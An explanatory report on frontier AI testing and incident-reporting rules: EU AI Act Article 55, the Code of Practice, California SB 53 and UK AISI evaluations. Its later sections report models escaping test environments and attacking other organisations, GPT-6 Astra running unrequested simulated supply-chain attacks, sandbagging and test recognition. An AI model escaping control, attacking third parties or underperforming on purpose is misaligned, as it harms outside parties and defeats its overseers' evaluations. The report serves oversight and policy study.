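# Adversarial testing and serious-incident reporting requirements for frontier AI models

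## What regulators ask of frontier AI developers

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It can write software, answer medical questions and summarise contracts, each about as well as any machine can. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop such models. In the last few years, several governments have required these developers to have people attack a model in tests before its release, or at least to disclose whether outsiders did so, and to report serious harm after release.

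Some of these duties are law, others come from voluntary codes, and much of what the companies do is covered by neither. The three are easy to confuse because the same test report may serve a statute, a code and a company's own policy.

### How a law picks out a frontier model

There is no agreed definition of a frontier model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define it as a model whose performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. They chose capability because it bears more directly on risk than computing power does. Legislators have mostly used computing power instead, measured by the number of arithmetic operations, largely additions and multiplications, used to train the model.

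The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and it classifies such a model as having systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning by the developer (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

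The Californian number has a federal ancestor. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, used 10^26 as its provisional line for models. It also obliged companies to report any large cluster of computers with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. That second figure gives a sense of scale. Running flat out, such a cluster would pass the European line in about 28 hours and the Californian one in under twelve days. (Real training runs take longer, because chips do not run at their theoretical maximum.)

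A compute threshold lets a developer work out before training starts whether the law will apply. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Newer models need fewer operations to reach the same ability, so one below the threshold may be as capable as an older one above it. Recital 111 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, therefore treats the threshold as an initial one, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can change the threshold and can also designate individual models based on their capabilities or impact. A model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider (the Act's word for the company that develops a model and places it on the market) may contest this by showing from the model's capabilities that it does not, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge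 explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

California can adjust its 10^26 threshold less easily because the Legislature must amend the statute to change it, though a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027. In its findings, the Legislature acknowledges that the models it left out, those from smaller companies or behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need a separate law.

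California also uses a revenue threshold, defining a "large" frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, the state's term for a short list of grave events, but only large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

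### Attacking a model on purpose

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means deliberately trying, by hand or with software, to make a model produce harmful output or behave dangerously. For example, a bakery puts a chatbot on its website and instructs it never to reveal the recipe for the house ginger cake. A tester asks for the recipe and is refused. She then claims to be the new head baker, asks for a shopping list for forty cakes, and finally asks for a rhyming poem about the cake that includes the quantities. If the poem contains them, she has found a flaw. If three of her twenty attempts work, the attack success rate is 15%. With a frontier model, the recipe might be for a pathogen, and the tester might need a doctorate to judge the quality of the answer.

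The White House's 2023 executive order on AI defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *AI hacking in the White House's executive order*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that this is much broader than the usual meaning in computer security, where a red team imitates an attacker. Under the order, testers would often use adversarial methods but did not have to. A company that reports having "red-teamed" a model may therefore have done only mild testing.

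It helps to keep red-teaming apart from four neighbours.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring key, such as 500 questions about baking. Every model gets the same questions in the same wording, so scores can be compared across models. A red-teamer bases each new attempt on the model's last answer, which finds more flaws but makes models harder to compare.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, while a safeguard test measures whether its protections hold. Testers can use red-teaming for either purpose. They often switch protections off for capability evaluations, since a refusal would hide the ability. A model with alarming abilities may have strong protections, and a feeble model may be harmless without any. The 2023 order classed a model as potentially dangerous by its abilities, even if technical safeguards were meant to keep users from exploiting them.

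An audit examines the company. If the bakery claims to try 200 tricks on every new version of its chatbot, an auditor asks for the logs and interviews the staff. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party work that evaluates a developer's systems and practices against relevant standards and verifies the developer's own safety and security claims. Both parts require deep, secure access to non-public information. Auditors might verify a training compute figure, for example, which matters because the thresholds above depend on that number and the developer is in the best position to know it.

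### Why testing comes with reporting

Testers look for failures before anyone comes to harm, but they cannot find them all. Millions of people use a general-purpose model, with purposes that no test team imagined. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, also found that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until the model is released. Incident reports are how a regulator learns what the tests missed. California's legislators justified reporting in their findings on the grounds that timely reports let the government monitor and respond if dangerous capabilities emerge.

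Regulators learn more when reporting rules cover near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as an intrusion that someone stops before any damage. Bengio and colleagues' glossary describes incident reporting as documenting and sharing cases in which a system failed or someone misused it "in a potentially harmful way", which is broad enough to include near misses. Laws tend to be narrower, and most of the items on California's list of reportable incidents require actual harm.

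Medicine and aviation also combine testing before release with incident reporting afterwards. A drug company runs trials before a regulator lets it sell a medicine, and doctors later report side effects too rare for the trials to show. Air-safety authorities certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, then collect reports of near collisions as well as crashes. Brundage and colleagues observe that cars, aircraft and food supplies often get more rigorous independent scrutiny than AI does, and that in many cases this scrutiny began only after major disasters. The comparison is imperfect because an AI system, unlike a pill, may act differently when it is being tested, and developers keep altering it after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

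### From war games to statutes

Red-teaming began in military planning, where one group played the enemy and attacked its own side's plan. Computer security adopted the idea. Companies hire professionals to find flaws in their networks and applications before criminals do, according to Federal News Network's *Why red-teaming is crucial to the success of Biden's executive order*.

The US executive order of 30 October 2023 brought red-teaming into federal policy on AI. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of the most powerful models to give the government their red-team results, and it told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for such tests. Until those guidelines existed, companies had to submit the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities,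 the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility of a model copying itself. On that wording, a company that had run no such tests had no results to submit. Gary Marcus, an AI entrepreneur and critic of the industry, complained in Defense One (2023) that the order, as he read it, only required companies to share their internal results, however bad the risks. He thought this was very far from the approval that the US Food and Drug Administration gives to drugs.

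The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents. In the United States, the states took the lead. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. China has built its own system, with a fixed test and deadlines for reporting incidents.

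The federal government has meanwhile tried to limit state regulation while taking a lighter role itself. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Another, dated 2 June 2026, invites developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), stresses that this review is voluntary and is not a licensing requirement.

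A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers who train models using more than 10^26 operations. As introduced in July 2026, it would also bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. In November, one of the bill's two sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Congress has not passed the bill. In early December, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

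### Five questions for any rule

Which developers must test their models depends on the thresholds and on how the duty is worded. The EU requires developers to run adversarial tests, which is a much heavier demand than requiring them to publish whether anyone ran one. California relies mainly on disclosure.

A company's own staff know its model best, but they work for the business that plans to release it. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest and mention internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. Independent external evaluators come from outside the company and have no stake in the result. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found safety problems before release that developers then addressed. External evaluators still depend on the company for access, though,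 and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence when an assessment using non-public information happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it.

What developers must report depends on how an incident is defined. A definition limited to deaths and catastrophes will yield few reports and leave out near misses. The definition also sets how closely the model must be linked to the harm. The EU's definition of "serious incident" includes events that lead to a listed harm directly or indirectly. The word "indirectly" is especially important when a person harms himself after months of talking to a chatbot.

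Developers report serious incidents to the AI Office in the EU, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, and to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in California. Deadlines range from hours to weeks, and when a deadline starts running can matter as much as its length. If it runs from discovery, as it does in California, a company that does not look for incidents may never trigger it.

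Violations of SB 53 carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million each, which only California's Attorney General can seek, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Voluntary schemes have no formal penalty for developers who decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the June 2026 review could leave gaps if major developers do so. Developers may still face informal consequences. The Service also reports that the administration, outside that voluntary process, required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

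## The EU's duty to test: Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Two points in the first paragraph of Article 55 of the AI Act concern testing. Under point (a), a provider must evaluate its model in line with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation has to include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", with the aim of finding and reducing systemic risks. Under point (b), the provider must assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, along with their sources, whether these arise from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it. (Points (c) and (d) deal with serious incidents and cybersecurity.)

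The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the businesses that build on them. A model that helps people make a pathogen probably poses such a risk.

Beyond this, the statute gives providers few instructions. Most of the practical detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice. The biggest difference between the two is that the Code requires outside testers, with exceptions, while Article 55 doesn't mention them.

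### The wording of the article

The Act's call for "standardised protocols" was odd in 2024, when hardly any existed for frontier models, and a standard for red-teaming is still being developed. The legislators seem to have expected this gap, since Annex XI, which lists the technical documentation a provider must keep, requires evaluation results based on available public protocols or, failing those, on other methods. A sensible reading is that a provider should test even without a standard, using published, repeatable methods where they exist and explaining its own where they do not.

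The Act does not define "state of the art", but the term means that the duty changes as the field advances. A set of questions that was hard for a model in 2024 may be trivial for its successor, and a provider that kept using it would no longer meet the duty.

Adversarial testing is the only kind of evaluation that point (a) names, so a provider cannot replace it with benchmarks. But the article sets no minimum number of attempts and no pass mark. One afternoon of well-documented attacks on a model would count as adversarial testing, though the provider would struggle to call it state of the art. Point (b) partly makes up for the missing pass mark by requiring a provider that finds a serious risk to reduce it.

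Point (a) places the duty to test on the provider but does not specify who must carry out the testing. Annex XI requires a description, where applicable, of measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing". Recital 114, which can help courts interpret the law but creates no duties of its own, mentions testing, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Both passages present external testing as an option. The summary in the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists model evaluations among the extra duties for these models, also without specifying who carries them out.

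Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon in November 2026 that the AI Act obliges providers of very capable models to use external experts to test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 does not contain that requirement on its face. She may have been treating the Code of Practice as part of the Act, or the Commission may think that "as appropriate" and "state of the art", read together, rule out purely internal testing of the largest models. That reading is arguable, but the Commission has not yet defended it in a formal decision.

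### What signatories agree to test

The Code has three chapters, and only the one on safety and security concerns Article 55. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. Following them helps a provider demonstrate compliance, but according to the chapter's opening objectives, doing so is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

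The European Commission counts most of the relevant providers as signatories of the Code. Its list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). When the Code came out in July 2025, Meta announced that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

Every signatory must assess four risks:

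- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers

A signatory must also look beyond this list for systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must write scenarios for how each risk it identifies might come about.

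Signatories complete a full assessment before placing a model on the market. During development, they run lighter, often automated tests at trigger points they choose, such as when training compute passes a certain figure. They carry out a new full assessment when something materially undermines the original case for release, such as the model gaining new tools, a near miss, or better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. For their most capable models, signatories also update the assessment every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is less than a month away, or the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed.

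The Code suggests red-teaming as one of several evaluation methods, along with question sets, simulations and uplift studies (which measure how much more people can do with the model than without it). But when signatories test safeguards, they must check whether these hold against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its refusals) and fine-tuning attacks (further training that removes those refusals). The more a release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly they must test it. Every evaluation programme must also include some open-ended testing, to catch behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

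### How hard the testers must try

Samwald and colleagues define best practice as what providers themselves accept as best, and the state of the art as the forefront of the field, "beyond best practice". So a signatory cannot satisfy the Code by copying its competitors. However, the chapter permits a less advanced method if it is enough to rule out the risk conclusively.

Much of the difficulty lies in elicitation, the technical work of bringing out everything a model can do. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a practice server on any one attempt. A tester who tries once will usually record a failure, but a patient criminal who tries 50 times has about a 92% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. The Code therefore asks testers to match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model and the tools and software that ordinary customers will connect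 to it. It also asks them to guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test.

The results must be valid within the test, which requires, for example, adequate samples and questions that were not in the model's training data. They must also be informative about the model's behaviour outside the test, and other researchers must be able to reproduce them.

An evaluation team needs both technical skill and knowledge of the subject. As a guide, the Code suggests a doctorate or equivalent research experience, three years' relevant work, or authorship of a recognised evaluation method. The team should get:

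- the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse requests
- the model's chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and, where appropriate, its internal activations
- the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), earlier test results and relevant training data
- enough computing power, staff and engineering help to repeat tests and fix bugs
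- enough time, with at least 20 business days as the figure for most risks and methods

The 20 days are an example and do not bind a signatory in every case, but they give the AI Office a figure to compare a company's schedule with. Article 55 contains no such figure.

The signatory then decides whether the risks are acceptable, using tiers that it defines itself and must justify to the AI Office. The tiers must be measurable, at least one must be above the model's current level, and the decision must include a safety margin. If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory must fix the problem or hold the model back.

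A signatory explains its decision to release a model in a Model Report. The report contains the reasons for going ahead, the conditions under which those reasons would fail, all relevant evaluation results, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let an official check whether, say, a model "failed" a chemistry test because of a software bug. The AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. If the Office believes that a signatory is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The Code does not require the AI Office to approve the release.

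### The rule on outside evaluators

In addition to running its own tests, a signatory must have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues define an evaluator as independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company or its affiliates and reaches its conclusions free of the company's control. It is not obvious when a fee becomes financial dependence, though an evaluator that earns a tenth of its income from one developer is easier to defend as independent than one that earns nine-tenths.

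Independent evaluators must also have significant expertise in the risk and experience in testing models, keep information secure, and agree to protect commercial secrets if they need to see any. They then receive the same kind of access, information, time and resources as the company's own team, although the company may run background checks on people who could reach unreleased model parameters. The company may not store or analyse test prompts and the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise, it could block those particular prompts without fixing the underlying weakness.

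The first of two exemptions applies when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication or have gone through a full assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. The signatory must also know the reference model in detail and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must introduce no materially different risk scenario, score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks (apart from negligible or harmless increases), and have no known difference in design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. Signatories make the comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for manipulation but not for cyberattacks.

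The second exemption applies when a signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator. The signatory must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Under either exemption, it must justify the missing evaluation in the Model Report. If it used external evaluators, it must explain its choice and attach any reports they have made available. The evaluators keep control over publication, subject to confidentiality agreements.

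To support outside research after release, the Code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chains of thought where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. The similar-model exemption applies here too, but the exemption for a failed search does not.

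Companies may not retaliate against these researchers by legal or technical means, for example by suing them or closing their accounts over their findings. In return, the researchers must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's published disclosure procedure. That procedure cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless exceptional circumstances require longer. A flaw that would let anyone extract instructions for a weapon might justify a longer delay.

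### A release from start to finish

A hypothetical company, Larkspur, has signed the chapter, already sells a model called Finch 2 and wants to release Finch 3 in 16 weeks. It first compares the two models. Their manipulation scores are equal and nothing else relevant has changed, so Larkspur needs no outside evaluator for that risk. But Finch 3 scores 61% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, against Finch 2's 48%, and is also better at hacking and at working unsupervised, so Larkspur needs outside evaluators for the other three risks.

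Larkspur runs a public call from week 1 to week 4. A university biosecurity laboratory and a computer-security firm apply and qualify. A second computer-security firm is ineligible because Larkspur's parent company owns 30% of it. The only applicants for loss of control are two capable researchers, whom Larkspur rejects on security grounds because they keep their test logs on personal laptops. It finds nobody else for that area.

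After two weeks of contracts and background checks, the evaluators have 20 business days, weeks 7 to 10, to run their tests. The biologists start with a version of Finch 3 that never refuses and find that it can guide a novice through a step that most students fail. Then they attack the version customers will use. Of 400 attempts, 12 produce the forbidden help, an attack success rate of 3%, compared with the 1% that Larkspur's own team had reported.

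Larkspur spends the next three weeks adding a filter. The biologists then try again with new prompts, since repeating the old ones would mostly show whether the filter had learned them. One attempt in 400 now works, and Larkspur must decide whether that rate is acceptable under its own criteria. Larkspur has only internal results for loss of control, which put Finch 3 just under the company's limit. No outsider has checked those results, so Larkspur widens the safety margin and ships the model without the feature that lets it run unattended overnight.

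The company must confirm its general safety framework at least two weeks before release, so the framework is final by week 14. In week 16 the company puts Finch 3 on the market and files the Model Report, which includes the biologists' findings, the reasons for choosing those biologists, the random samples and an account of the failed search. Officials may therefore read about the 3% on the day customers start using the model, or three weeks later if Larkspur files an interim report first.

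### Do the exemptions empty the rule?

In the example, Larkspur itself decided that the two researchers were unqualified, that its search was adequate and that its wider margin made up for the missing evaluation. A less scrupulous company could write a call for evaluators that few could answer, wait 20 business days and then release the model based on its own tests. The Code sets no minimum fee and does not require a second search. On this view, the requirement is closer to a recommendation, because a company can escape it by failing to comply.

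The similar-model exemption is open to a related criticism because a model sold before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if no outsider ever tested it. A signatory could also release a series of models, each trivially more capable than the last. Each might pass a comparison with its predecessor even as the total increase becomes large. The Code's safety margin for uncertain comparisons makes this harder but does not rule it out.

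The argument for the exemption is that few evaluators are qualified. Someone who tests a model for help with biological weapons needs to know virology, be able to get the best out of a language model, and keep the results secret from anyone who would misuse them. They must also be free for a month at roughly the time the developer chooses. Without the exemption, companies would have to postpone releases for reasons unrelated to danger or hire whoever was available. A weak evaluation that looks official might be worse than admitting that none took place.

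I find the scarcity argument persuasive as a reason for having an exemption, and less so as a defence of this one.

The similar-model exemption is probably narrow at the frontier, since developers rarely release a flagship that scores no higher than the last one. The failed-search exemption is looser, and outsiders cannot easily tell how often companies use it, because the full Model Reports go to the AI Office and the public gets at most a summary. The shortage of independent evaluators should ease. The Commission may now keep a standing list of independent experts for its own evaluations, and if such a list held 20 names, a company would find it harder to claim that it couldn't find anyone suitable.

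### Providers that have not signed, and a future standard

A provider that doesn't sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. It must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, under Article 55(2). The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggested that such a provider compare its measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. A non-signatory with no outside evaluators could cite Recital 114, which refers to "internal or independent external testing", but it would have to persuade the Commission that its internal tests were good enough.

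A harmonised standard, meaning a European technical standard written at the Commission's request, would carry more legal weight than the Code. A provider that followed it would have a presumption of conformity for the duties it covered, and the Commission would have to show why the provider had still fallen short. Providers may rely on the Code only until such a standard is published. Standard-setters would have to decide whether to include outside evaluation, and with what exemptions.

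### What the Commission can do

The AI Office's powers over these providers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties did. Before then, the Office depended on voluntary cooperation. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May 2026, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to a similar offer.

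The Office prefers to begin with what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. If these are not enough, it can formally request documents and information under Article 91. It can also conduct its own evaluation of a model under Article 92 if the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel.

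*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how such an evaluation works. The European Commission can ask for the source code, the model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) and the infrastructure the model runs on, with access that can match or exceed that of the provider's own employees. It can make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the officials are testing. It may also appoint independent experts, after considering any shared ownership or staff and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. That could further shrink the small pool of evaluators, since the Commission may see those that recently worked for a developer as less independent.

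Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict access to a model, withdraw it or recall it. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission impose interim measures on the basis of a prima facie breach, including an order that keeps a model off the market. Such an order is the closest thing the EU system has to a veto before release, but the Commission would need to learn of the danger in time to use it.

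Fines under Article 101 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% figure is higher once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Providers can be fined for breaching their duties, refusing access, ignoring an order or giving misleading answers. They have at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings.

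### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives this date and describes the requests in detail. A legal analysis on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and Mätzler was closer to the events.

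According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring models after release. Another, on transparency and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Some press accounts merged the two and reported that more than 30 companies had received questions about safety. Mätzler confirms that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions on Article 55. He also infers that the Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to meet the substance of its three chapters in another way.

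The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site heise. The Commission has not announced an Article 92 evaluation of any model.

The Office has since turned to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke out of test environments during the summer and attacked other organisations. ECO reported that Virkkunen said on the Lisbon visit that the Office had sent both companies questions the previous Friday, 6 November, about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who date questions about the incidents to October, so there may have been more than one round. The Office received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's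 *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The sources acknowledged that the Act exempts some research activity, but thought the escapes might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument would rest on point (b) of Article 55, which refers to risks from a model's development. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

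## How outside experts have tested frontier models

Under the Code of Practice, outside evaluators should get about 20 business days with a model, including a version that does not refuse requests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked AI models' hacking skills since 2023, has no such right and tests what developers agree to show it. Even so, in 2026 it tested two of that year's most capable models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its results give a fair idea of what a legal duty to allow such testing would achieve.

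### Claude Mythos Preview, April and May

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release, calling it too powerful. AISI ran two kinds of test on the model and described them in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

In a capture-the-flag task, the model must find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve hidden text. On expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI averaged five runs and allowed up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) in each. In a later AISI comparison, reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the same model scored 68.6%, slightly behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 71.4%.

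The second kind of test used a cyber range, a simulated network that the model attacks. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, and did so in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is little evidence of its skill with industrial systems.

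Because the sample is small, three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The ranges were also easier than most real targets, since nobody was defending them and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended company networks that the attacker has already entered. It did not say whether the model could attack a well-defended one.

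AISI's account does not cover who asked for the test, what terms Anthropic set for access, or whether any safeguards were off. If safeguards were on, some of the failures may have been refusals.

On 13 May, AISI reported on a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The higher score on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, because the newer of two equally skilled versions would lead by that much almost one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence, since no model had finished that test before.

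A certificate based on the April test would have been out of date within about five weeks, although the model was still called Mythos Preview. AISI's forecasts went out of date almost as quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. A law that requires external testing "before release" needs to specify how much a model may change before the test no longer counts.

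### GPT-6 Astra, September

AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block hacking requests. This time AISI assessed the model's conduct as well as its skill. It put Astra in a simulation and recorded whether the model attacked targets outside its assignment.

In UK government tests, GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs without being asked to, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people rely on. The simulated victims were volunteers who maintain open-source software, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket.

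OpenAI's own tests had the opposite result. In Astra's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, OpenAI said the model was better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI had replayed more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks in a simulation. According to Socket, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times, or about 6 and 13 times per 10,000 tasks.

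Both results can be right, because OpenAI used everyday coding work, while AISI built a situation in which an attack was possible and removed the classifiers. AISI also counted completed attacks, so of two models equally inclined to attack, the more skilful would score worse. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, limits what its alignment results show. Still, AISI's test gives reason to doubt the conclusion a reader would draw from OpenAI's figures alone, that Astra was the safer of the two models in this respect.

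AISI's findings came out on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began rolling out Astra. OpenAI may have seen the findings earlier, but its first customers could not have read them before they started using the model.

Private firms also tested Astra. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the AI security firm Irregular used three sets of tasks and reported a sharp rise in hacking ability. In one set, the model attacked current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. This is closer to real hacking than a test on a cyber range, but each successful attack reveals a real flaw that the tester must keep secret until the manufacturer fixes it. OpenAI's own red-teaming of Astra's safeguards was partly automated. OpenAI says it re-ran jailbreaks from earlier periods and then tested the model against its latest automated attackers.

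### What a tester can conclude from each kind of access

Suppose a tester with an ordinary paid account asks a model to help her break into a network. If it refuses, she has learned how the product on sale responds to that request. If she tries 300 different approaches and all of them fail, she can be about 95% confident that attacks like hers work less than 1% of the time. She still can't tell whether the model is unable to help or is only refusing, and a more skilled attacker might succeed.

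A tester can measure a model's ability directly by using a version that has no filters and does not refuse. This is the right measure for someone worried about thieves who steal the model or criminals who find a new jailbreak, but it overstates the danger from ordinary customers, who never see this version. The first joint test by the British and American AI safety institutes, in November 2024, looked at both ability and safeguards. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, jailbreaks drew out answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards should have blocked, but the model solved only 36% of apprentice-level hacking tasks. Its limited ability reduced the harm that jailbreaks could do.

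Access to a model's reasoning helps an outside tester explain a result. For example, a model that failed a task may have written beforehand that a high score could delay its release, and a model that behaved well may have written that the scenario looked like a test. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) had this access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. Written reasoning may leave things out, so reasoning that shows no sign of a problem is weaker evidence than reasoning that reveals one.

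An outside expert who has the model's weights can train away its refusals, as a thief could, and study its internal activity directly instead of relying on what it writes. This access supports the firmest conclusions about the worst case. But the weights are also what a developer most needs to protect, and a leak can't be undone.

Some questions are about the company rather than the model, such as whether anyone reads the alarms its monitoring raises. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. An outsider may notice some gaps in a company's records only on site. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. They needed six days over three visits and received fuller transcripts only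 on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

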